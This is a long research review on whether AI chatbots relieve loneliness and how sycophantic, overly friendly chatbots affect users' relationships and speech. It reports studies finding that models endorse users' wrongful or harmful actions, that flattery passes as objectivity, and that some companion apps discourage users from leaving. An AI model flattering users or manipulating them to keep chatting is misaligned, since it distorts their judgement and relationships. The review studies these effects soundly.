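A larger experiment in 2024 shows more clearly what produced the relief. Researchers randomly assigned 1,381 people to talk for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, which ran on the same model with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points (0.30 SD) among people who talked to a caring companion and by 2.1 points among those who talked to a formal assistant. It did not change among those whose chatbot could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. All three groups spent the same time typing to a machine, so the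 difference must come from how the chatbot talked. People rated the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. Feeling heard also accounted for more of the relief than how competent the chatbot seemed.

People who are asked about loneliness right after talking to an unusually caring chatbot can guess what the researchers hope to find. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness only after the conversation, so that earlier questions could not bring it to mind. The companion group was still 11 points less lonely than the group with the limited bot (0.40 SD). Some people may have guessed anyway, but I doubt that guessing explains all of an effect this consistent.

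### Relief that is gone by the next day

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment. Of the people who finished it, 314 had talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day, and 362 had only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell after the chat on all seven days, by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 SD).

The relief did not build up over the week, however. Jessie's users averaged 36.6 on loneliness before a chat and 30.7 after one. After chatting, they were about 5 points less lonely than the comparison group, a gap that did not widen. That puts the comparison group at roughly 36, so users came to each day's chat about as lonely as people who had no chatbot.

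The researchers changed their wording to reflect this. They wrote in the abstract of the 2024 working paper that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but in the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), they wrote of "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". Erik Hermann, a marketing professor, likewise praised the work in Stanford Social Innovation Review as rigorous evidence of "momentary relief".

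The experiment does not show whether the relief lasts ten minutes or most of the evening. Suppose a chat makes someone 6 points less lonely for one hour. Averaged over 16 waking hours, that is an improvement of about 0.4 points, or 1.5 points if the relief lasts four hours. A survey about how people generally feel would hardly detect either improvement, but someone who dreads the hour before bed might greatly value relief during that hour.

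The comparison group also shows why studies need one. Its average loneliness fell 11%, from 37.1 on the second day to 33.1 on the fifth, though its members only answered questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that being asked about their feelings every day may have felt like a kind of attention. UNIST, a South Korean university, reports that loneliness fell by 15% among 176 people who used the social chatbot Iruda 2.0 for four weeks. That study had no comparison group, so some or all of the fall could have happened without the chatbot.

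### A stranger, a chatbot and a diary

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested for lasting change. The study began as her thesis at the University of British Columbia, and she and her colleagues published it in a journal in 2026. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have just left family and friends. For two weeks, each student texted another randomly chosen first-year student, texted a chatbot named Sam, or wrote one sentence a day about their life.

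The researchers tried to make Sam an ideal friend, drawing on decades of work on what makes a friend supportive. They told Sam to listen, validate feelings, show pleasure at good news and ask follow-up questions. Sam remembered earlier conversations and used emojis. Students sent Sam about as many messages as they sent each other, eight to ten a day.

Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer and by around 2% in both the chatbot and diary groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot, Sam, helped with bad moods more than the diary did. Li told an interviewer that this made Sam "a digital painkiller", which treats the symptom for a while (Hepburn, *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*).

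The researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the students with a human partner kept writing, compared with 14% of those with Sam and 3% of the diary writers. About a third of those with a human partner also exchanged contact details. The students may have liked human partners more, but a message from another student also creates some obligation to answer.

Each group had only about 100 students, so the study could easily have missed a small lasting benefit from Sam. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model much weaker than current ones. A stronger model might do better, although Sam does not seem to have failed for lack of warmth. The researchers used software to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored well above the human partners for empathy.

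The students showed much less empathy to Sam than to each other. Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot* quotes the researchers' suggestion that people "may also need the opportunity to provide empathy". Turkle makes the same argument about reciprocity, and this is the first experimental result that supports it. However, it is only a correlation within the experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to give more or less empathy.

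An earlier trial, which De Freitas and colleagues cite, makes me doubt that giving support is essential. During the Covid-19 pandemic, trained laypeople phoned adults for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and the adults' loneliness fell over four weeks. The callers' job was to show empathy, so the adults presumably received far more support than they gave. The calls may have helped simply because another person chose to make them.

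### Would a stranger far away have helped as much?

Besides texting, a fellow student who lives nearby can invite someone to a study group, introduce friends or turn up at the same party, none of which Sam can do. If that is why the peer group became less lonely, the study is better evidence for the value of knowing one more person on campus than for the effect of conversation.

Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. That let them picture each other's faces and perhaps built some trust. Pairing students at distant universities who never meet would solve both problems. If these students still became less lonely than Sam's users, the benefit would have to come from the texting itself or from knowing that they were texting a person.

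Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, told UBC that students have many chances to meet people, and that chatbots might still be valuable to someone more isolated, such as an elderly adult. People that isolated may have no one to talk to instead of a chatbot.

### Setting a model's friendliness on a dial

Li's team compared a friendly chatbot with a person. Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, asked instead what friendliness itself does to people over a month. Their two trials included 3,534 people. To vary friendliness without changing much else about the model, they used a steering vector, which works like this:

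1. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers.
2. The researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a distant reply to the same message.
3. They trained a further list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it at a middle layer makes the friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes the distant ones more likely.
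4. They multiplied the vector by a number, λ, before adding it. This is the dial.

numbers used at that layer = normal numbers + λ × steering vector

The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and at 0 the model behaves normally. In a separate check, 297 people found that the model became steadily friendlier as λ rose, and it remained coherent.

Written instructions such as "be warm" are a simpler way to make a chatbot friendly, but users can undo them. In the researchers' tests, simulated users asked the model to change its style halfway through a conversation. Models that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model, tested at settings slightly beyond those in the trials, hardly changed.

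The dial changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. The sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so some of the apparent effects of friendliness in the trials may be due to flattery.

The main trial involved four weeks of weekday chats, and the researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants a subject as well as a version. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half debated UK policy. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between a month of chats and a single chat are weaker evidence than comparisons between friendly and distant versions.

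### What a month of friendliness did

The table shows how people with the friendly versions (λ above 0) differed from people with the distant versions (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Friendly compared with distant |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chat was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the chat was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the AI was | No reliable difference |
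| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (could be chance) |

The friendly versions lost most of their advantage because people found them slightly less engaging with each session and warmed to the distant versions at about the same rate. Someone who tries both kinds for ten minutes would therefore overestimate how much more they will enjoy the friendly one a month later. Developers who train models on people's reactions to single replies make the same mistake, as Denton and colleagues also argue.

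Even at first, people liked the model most at λ = 0.5 and liked the friendliest version less. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as λ = 0.28. Models were getting friendlier each year, so they were moving towards the setting that people found most appealing and grew most attached to.

The social health score combines questions about loneliness with questions about how much contact people have with friends and family. The true effect of friendliness on this score plausibly lies between −0.02 and +0.10 SD. That estimate is much more precise than Li's team could get with 100 people per group, and it practically rules out a large lasting benefit from friendliness. The trial couldn't test whether talking to an AI is itself beneficial, because everybody in it talked to one.

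This is more consistent with the Jessie experiments than it seems. A friendly chatbot did better than a formal one in those experiments too, but only in the minutes after a chat. In the month-long trial, the friendly versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation (2.5 points), and this boost also shrank over time. The deactivation trial is consistent with this pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI for two weeks were still less lonely two weeks later. If everyday chats built up lasting relief, giving them up should have made people lonelier.

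People who spent the month on emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (−0.06 SD). Compared with people who had only one session, they were no worse off, and the policy debaters were a little better off. Perhaps arguing about housing or taxes did people some good, while talking about their troubles was only as useful as other things they could have done with the time. I wouldn't give this result much weight, because the two trials recruited their participants separately.

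### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to get more of it). The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. For example, many people who pick up their phone for the fiftieth time that day don't expect to enjoy it much.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of such a split. As people enjoyed the friendly versions less, they felt sadder when each week's chats ended. This alone need not be unhealthy, since attachment between people often deepens after the first excitement wears off. But friends who grow attached usually also come to feel better understood, whereas participants in the trial felt less understood over the month, especially by the friendly versions.

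At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. Overall, people with friendly versions were not reliably more likely to say goodbye than people with distant ones. Some commercial companions discourage users from leaving when they try to, which could make users want to chat more without enjoying it more.

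To see how common the split was, the researchers sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23.0% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. But this combination was less common than chance would produce. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would have shown both changes. Wanting and liking therefore tended to move together.

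The comparison between versions is more informative. Roughly 25% of people who got a friendly version showed the split, compared with 21% of those who got a distant one, or about one more person in every 23. When friendly chats about emotional topics are compared with distant chats about policy, the difference was one more person in every 11. But the study measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and the answers rose most in the last week, just before the study ended, so people may have been sad to finish a pleasant routine without depending on it.

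### The same words from a machine

If comfort from a chatbot doesn't last as long as comfort from a stranger, the reason could be what the chatbot writes or the fact that it is a machine. Researchers can separate the two by showing everyone the same message but telling some people that a chatbot wrote it and others that a person did.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, when they believed a person had sent it. Those who suspected that this person had used AI valued the reply less. The label made the most difference for replies that shared the participant's feelings or expressed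 care.

This makes sense, because "I'm so sorry, that must hurt" is partly a report of the speaker's own feelings. Almost all the chatbot users interviewed in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) described AI empathy as a simulation. One said that you "fake yourself into believing that they really do have empathy" because it is comforting.

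But AI also tends to write better comforting messages than people do, which can make up for the effect of labeling them as AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested both effects in 2024 by varying who wrote a reply and who appeared to have written it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when every reply was labeled correctly, people felt equally heard by AI and humans. This comparison is the closest to ordinary use, since chatbot users know they are talking to a chatbot.

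Studies disagree about how much labelling advice as AI-written affects the way readers rate it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate advice to someone facing a break-up, and found little evidence that the label mattered. Readers gave AI-written advice 4.13 out of 5 when they thought a person had written it and 3.91 when they thought an AI had, a difference of about 0.23 SD. The label made even less difference to ratings of human-written advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reported a similar drop in perceived empathy, 0.27 SD, but treated it as clear evidence. The conclusions differ partly because Festor and colleagues set a strict threshold for evidence. Their readers were also judging advice to somebody else, and a person in pain may care more about who is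 talking.

People mostly prefer a human when given a choice. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. People then chose a reply from one of two accurately labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". They picked the human deck more often but rated the AI replies higher. People rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI replies may have scored higher partly because the people rating them were more receptive to AI at the time.

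These experiments all test single messages, and none measures whether anyone is less lonely a week later. They do make it less likely that Sam failed because of poor wording. A chatbot can match a person in a single reply and still do less to relieve loneliness over two weeks, because a relationship with a person can develop.

### A trial among people who have nobody to call

Nobody has yet properly tested chatbots on people with little human contact, for whom defenders make the strongest case. The students in Li's study had other people around them on campus. In the Seoul trial, older people receive AI calls, but everyone also gets home visits, and no group gets extra calls from a human for comparison.

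A better trial would recruit people who live alone and go days without a real conversation. Many charities that phone lonely people have more applicants than volunteers. Such a charity could fill its places by lottery, which is fair to the applicants and gives researchers random assignment. Applicants could draw one of four things:

- Some would get calls from a volunteer.
- Some would get calls of the same length and frequency from an AI that says it is an AI.
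- Some would get a daily question about how they are, with no conversation. The fall in loneliness in De Freitas and colleagues' comparison group shows why this group is necessary.
- Some would wait six months and then choose whichever kind of call they prefer.

The researchers should ask about loneliness at random times of day, including on days without a call, to find out whether the relief lasts for minutes, hours or days. They should ask again some months after the calls stop. Calls from an AI might make someone less inclined to answer the door to a neighbour, so the researchers also need to record from the start how much time people spend with others. Zhang and colleagues could not do this in their study of Character.AI users.

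The sample size would depend on which question matters most. By the rule of thumb, it takes about 400 people per group to find out whether AI calls beat a daily question by 0.2 SD. Showing that the calls work as well as a volunteer is harder, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. The researchers would have to decide in advance how much worse than a volunteer the AI could be and still count as equally good. If they allowed 0.1 SD, they would need about 1,600 people in each of the AI and volunteer groups, and few charities could provide 1,600 volunteers.

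The smaller trial would be more useful anyway. A council that can't find enough volunteers needs to know whether an AI call helps a lonely person more than simply being asked how they are, and whether the benefit lasts until the next morning.

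## Do habits formed with AI change how people treat and talk to each other?

Habits people pick up from AI can change how they treat their friends, even if they see them as often as ever. Researchers have found some signs of this carry-over in people's tone, their willingness to make up after a quarrel, and their choice of words, but mostly within minutes of a chat with AI. An irritating phone call can also make the next conversation less pleasant without changing anyone's character, so the harder question is whether any effect remains a month later.

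### Blaming ChatGPT, then writing to Jamie

*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) tested whether people who are harsh with a chatbot are then harsher with a colleague. The study recruited 200 Americans who supervised others at work. Each used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had led to health complaints, then asked twice for improvements in a randomly assigned tone. Some praised the model and told it to feel proud, some blamed it and told it to feel ashamed, some got angry with it, and the rest stayed neutral. Participants also asked the model whether the company should warn customers if doing so might lead to the loss of 200 jobs.

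Afterwards, participants had five minutes to answer an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who admitted to forgetting a critical test on a new product. They were not supposed to use AI. To catch anyone who did, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious". People couldn't see it, but a chatbot would read it if someone pasted the task in. The researchers threw out 19 replies that contained the word. Two raters, who didn't know how each person had treated the model, scored the emails from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The analysis covers 151 emails.

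| What the raters scored | After blaming the model | After praising it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

The gap in negative emotion is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for such a short exercise, though even the emails written after blame were fairly mild on average.

The table compares blame with praise because Bernays and colleagues report that difference. They report no significant difference between blame and a neutral tone, so blame may have made people harsher, praise may have made them kinder, or both. They also report no such effect for people who got angry with the model, which would be surprising if hostility toward the model simply carried over to people. But with about 38 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 SD or more, by the rule of thumb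 for sample sizes, so it could easily have missed moderate effects.

Because the researchers assigned the tone, the result can't be due to unpleasant people being rude to everyone. But participants were following instructions that defined the emotion and gave an example of how to express it, and soon afterwards they wrote to someone else who had done poor work. Some may have kept using a style they had just practised, or guessed that the researchers expected them to. People who choose to swear at a chatbot, as many users do, might feel differently afterwards.

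Another weakness is that the email analysis leaves out about a quarter of the participants. If people who found it silly to shame a chatbot were more likely to drop out of the blame group, the groups were no longer comparable. The analysis of the model's answers used even fewer people, 131, because 64 participants had not asked for the statement as instructed, so some people in the email analysis must not have followed the earlier instructions.

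Bernays and colleagues call for longer studies, including research on whether habitual hostility towards AI makes communication at work more negative. Even a short-lived effect could matter. If blaming a chatbot makes someone a little harsher for 20 minutes, and they do it ten times a day, their colleagues could notice. Blaming the chatbot may not even help get the work done, since raters found that the model improved its statement more after praise than after neutral requests, but not reliably more after blame.

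### Children who learned to say "bungo"

Many parents fear that children who give orders to Siri or Alexa will start to speak to people the same way, and some researchers have called for voice assistants with a "politeness mode". In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether children who learn a way of speaking from an agent also use it with people. They used an invented word, which the children could not have learned anywhere else.

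In the study, 22 children aged five to ten used a tablet to chat with an animated agent controlled by a hidden researcher. The agent told them that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that they could say "bungo" to speed it up. The children then talked to a different agent, to a parent and to a researcher they didn't know. Each slowed down at some point without mentioning the word. The parents later slowed their speech again at home.

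Of the 22 children, 77% said "bungo" to the second agent and 68% said it to their parent, but only four (18%) said it to the researcher. At home, 55% still used it.

The children also said the word differently to different people. With their parents, most were warm and playful, unlike with the agent, and some families turned the word into a private joke. With the researcher, they were more reserved and mostly followed ordinary manners. This fits the idea that people keep separate scripts for machines better than it fits the older claim that they apply the same social rules to everybody and everything. Even two-year-olds speak differently to a stranger than to a parent, so it would be surprising if older children spoke to everyone as they speak to Alexa.

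Few children used "bungo" with a stranger, but this is weak evidence that habits formed with AI don't carry over to other people. With only 22 children, the true share who would use it with a stranger could be from about 5% to 40%. The children also knew their parents would understand the word, because the parents had watched the agent teach it. And "bungo" isn't rude, so the result may not apply to habits like shouting. A child who has learned that shouting gets results might shout at people without thinking of it as something learned from a machine.

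In University of Washington (2021), Hiniker similarly says that agents might still subtly influence children's choice of words or tone. Apart from the activity at home, the study lasted less than an hour, and commercial voice assistants at the time could hardly hold a conversation. A child who talks to a current chatbot for an hour a day has far more to imitate. This influence could also be useful. Hiniker suggests that agents could teach children to name their feelings, which the children could then practise with their parents.

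### Advice that takes the user's side

Conversations with a chatbot can affect people's quarrels even if they don't copy how it behaves. A man who tells a chatbot about an argument with his brother and hears that he did nothing wrong may see less reason to apologise.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' actions in three sets of messages. In the first set, general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions in 39% of cases, and the models did so far more often. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on who was at fault. Voters had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The third set described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's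 signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

According to the published summary, AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". That figure is close to the average of the results for the three sets, and it makes sense only as a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The table compares participants who got flattering replies with those who got critical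 ones.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Willingness to repair covered actions such as apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The 10% fall in the live chat is about half a point on a seven-point scale. People had presumably already thought about their own quarrels, so one conversation was less likely to change their minds. The 10% figure is still the most relevant of the three, since people rarely ask a chatbot about an imaginary argument.

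In a preprint of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they asked people to recall fairly low-stakes conflicts in which it was unclear who was right. The effect could be smaller when someone knows they behaved badly. In a serious dispute, such as a divorce, an effect of the same size could do more harm.

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. A letter is closer to actual behaviour than a rating, but writing one for researchers is much easier than apologising to the other person directly.

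In the live chat, people rated the flattering AI's replies as better, trusted it more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them more flattering, as Denton and colleagues argued. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much, so disclosure rules would do little about this problem.

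### Why would flattery stop people from apologising?

Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this keeps users focused on themselves. The man who argued with his brother might learn a lot about his own need for respect without any mention of the long drive his brother had made to see him.

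This explanation is plausible, but the researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis. They did not test the explanation by giving some people a reply that took their side and also described the other person's view. Such a reply might work well, since a good friend often says "I'd have been furious too" before asking what the other person was thinking.

Users may also fail to notice the flattery. In an example from Stanford University (2026), someone asked whether it was wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. It never said the user was right, and its wording sounds like a neutral outsider's assessment. Participants often called the flattering models "fair" or "objective". In the experiment that varied the label,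 flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

### Did flattery do harm, or did criticism do good?

One group in the experiments heard that they were right and the other heard that they were wrong. Without a neutral adviser for comparison, the results can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement. If criticism caused most of the difference, the same figures would suggest that a frank chatbot makes people more willing to apologise.

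A later experiment lends some support to that reading. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Cheng, describes a test with 1,099 people that did use a neutral AI. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more and were no worse at seeing that person's side. This weakens the suggested explanation that flattery works by making people lose sight of the other person's view. It isn't a straightforward failure to replicate, though, because someone can blame a friend no more than before and still not apologise.

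The study's choice of human comparison, strangers with no stake in the dispute, is also debatable. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the study in a letter to *Science* in July 2026, according to the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and more. They say it is not yet known whether people close to the user would differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

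If someone would otherwise have called a friend, the chatbot should be compared with that friend. Friends also take sides, some more fiercely than any chatbot. But a friend may know the other person, may hear their version next week, and will have to live with the consequences if the two stop speaking.

Cheng and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced, but newer ones may be no less sycophantic. Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models, according to a Russian news report, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. They found that nearly half had disappeared, typically within 16 months of first being described, but that sycophancy was one of three that had got worse.

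### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest trial of flattery so far. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had none. Each dilemma involved something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery could easily do harm in these cases, so the effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

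The trial measured expectations of other people more than behaviour towards them. People with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 SD), but they spent no less time with others. They did not feel significantly less understood by other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

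This is the best experimental support so far for Turkle's claim that people start to judge each other by what a chatbot can deliver. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap between the chatbot and people's friends accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The gap narrowed because the chatbot had come closer to matching the friends, not because the friends had become worse company.

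In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic AI about a problem expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem would take more effort (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 SD). Someone who feels this way about a conflict may never raise it with the other person, who then has no chance to explain and might not know that anything is wrong.

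The result on satisfaction was exploratory, though the researchers had registered the measure in advance. It also compares only the flattering AI with the neutral one. The researchers measured satisfaction in the weeks between the first and last surveys, and the group without AI answered only those two surveys. So the trial can't show whether people with the neutral AI were more or less satisfied than they would have been without any AI. Flattery also didn't reduce people's openness to being wrong, which psychologists call intellectual humility. If a few weeks of agreement made people generally more stubborn, some sign of it should have appeared in that measure.

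Offering users a choice of style probably won't solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say its advice was objective.

### How to find a chatbot's words in human speech

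Vocabulary offers the most direct evidence that chatbots influence human conversation, because researchers can count words in recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended their study to podcasts published up to April 2026. They first asked OpenAI's models to polish tens of thousands of human texts, including scientific abstracts, emails and student essays. They gave a high "GPT score" to words that became much more common in the polished versions. "Delve" scored at or near the top for the early models.

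A rise in "delve" in written text is weak evidence that people's own word use has changed, since ChatGPT may have written the text. The researchers therefore looked for unscripted speech. They kept only podcasts with at least two speakers who took turns, and used software to identify spontaneous talk by its sound. They trained the software on short clips that human listeners had rated for how scripted they were, based on signs such as hesitations and repeated words. This left about 825,000 episodes and 737,000 hours of conversation.

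Words also go in and out of fashion without any help from AI. To allow for this, Yakura and colleagues used a method called synthetic control, which works like this for "delve":

1. They calculated the share of episodes that contained the word in each month.
2. Among words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, they found a weighted mix whose use had followed that of "delve" in the years before ChatGPT. They left out close synonyms such as "explore", because ChatGPT could have affected those as well.
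3. They followed the same mix after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without it.
4. They compared the two:

effect = (actual use − use predicted by the mix) ÷ use predicted by the mix

Thirteen to 18 months after the release, speakers used "delve" in an estimated 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the mix predicted. With invented counts, that would be 144 of every 10,000 episodes instead of 100. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports.

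To check the timing, the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no upturn in words typical of ChatGPT after any of them. The pattern also extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, while only two clearly declined.

### Three other ways to allow for ordinary change

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, studied machine-learning researchers, who presumably read more chatbot prose than most people. They counted eight words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "significant" and "crucial", in more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 conference talks. Few comparison groups of similarly common words changed as much in frequency. The eight words became more common in both abstracts and talks, but the rise was less steep in talks. Geng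 and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some speakers may have written their talks with ChatGPT.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) measured how often 20 words that AI overuses, such as "delve", appeared in 22 million words of unscripted talk from 17 science and technology podcasts. Combined use of these words rose by roughly 23%, while use of their synonyms hardly changed. If podcasters had simply been talking more about research, synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate" should have risen too.

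Fourteen words became more common, while six, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common. One of the five clear increases was in "align", which people who discuss AI have a reason to say more often because alignment is one of the field's main topics. The mix of podcasts also changed, with one long interview show, *Lex Fridman*, supplying about a fifth of the words before 2022 and nearly a third afterwards. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change, and the much larger study by Yakura and colleagues deserves more weight.

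The same thing may be happening outside English, at least in writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news articles from 2020–2021 with those from 2023–2024. Words typical of AI became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15%, while comparison words fell by 4.5%. But journalists may have used AI to write or edit some of these articles, so the results are weaker evidence of a change in how they talk.

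### "Mug" or "cup"?

Podcasts can't show whether speakers got "delve" from a chatbot, from something they read, or from another podcaster. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot always wrote "mug" to some players and "cup" to others, and it did the same with other pairs of synonyms.

During the game, players used a word in 61% of their spoken descriptions if the chatbot had used it, and in 17% if the chatbot had used the alternative. After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, they described new pictures for another person to identify later. No chatbot was present this time, and the figures were 58% and 23%. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

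People carry a chatbot's words into speech meant for another person, usually without realising it. They also pick up words from each other all the time. Someone who shares an office with an Australian, for example, may start to say "arvo" for "afternoon". Yakura and colleagues note that the chatbot's effect was about as large as the effect found in studies of human conversation. The difference is that hundreds of millions of people talk to the same chatbot, ChatGPT.

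### What a word says about a friendship

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts. By then, journalists and social media users had made the word well known as a sign of AI writing, and people may have avoided it so as not to sound like a chatbot. OpenAI's newer models also used it less, so people may just have come across it less often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which were mocked less, stayed popular.

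Speakers picked up a word from a machine and then largely dropped it, so vocabulary is poor support for the theory of robotoid humanness, which predicts that people will gradually come to talk like machines. A stronger test would be to check whether people leave out personal details, such as the funeral in the story of the late parcel, when they complain to a human.

Word counts are also weak evidence of how people treat each other. A woman who has started to say "meticulous" may listen to her sister as patiently as before. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno similarly treat the spread of chatbot vocabulary as evidence that AI influences how people express themselves, but not that people let AI make their decisions. Yakura and colleagues ask whether "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" might spread in the same way. That is possible, but people have more reason to resist a new opinion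 about their marriage than a harmless synonym.

Using words picked up from chatbots, such as "delve," could change how listeners treat the speaker. Yakura and colleagues warn that people may come to associate such words with low skill or uncritical use of AI. This would be hard on non-native speakers, who may have learned them to sound competent.

### Would any of it last a month?

Lasting carry-over would be easiest to test in vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues could invite their players back after a month and show them more pictures of mugs. Each player saw a randomly chosen word, so if the "mug" group still said "mug" more often, the chatbot would be the cause. Having some of the players repeat the game every day for a few weeks would show whether regular use makes the habit last.

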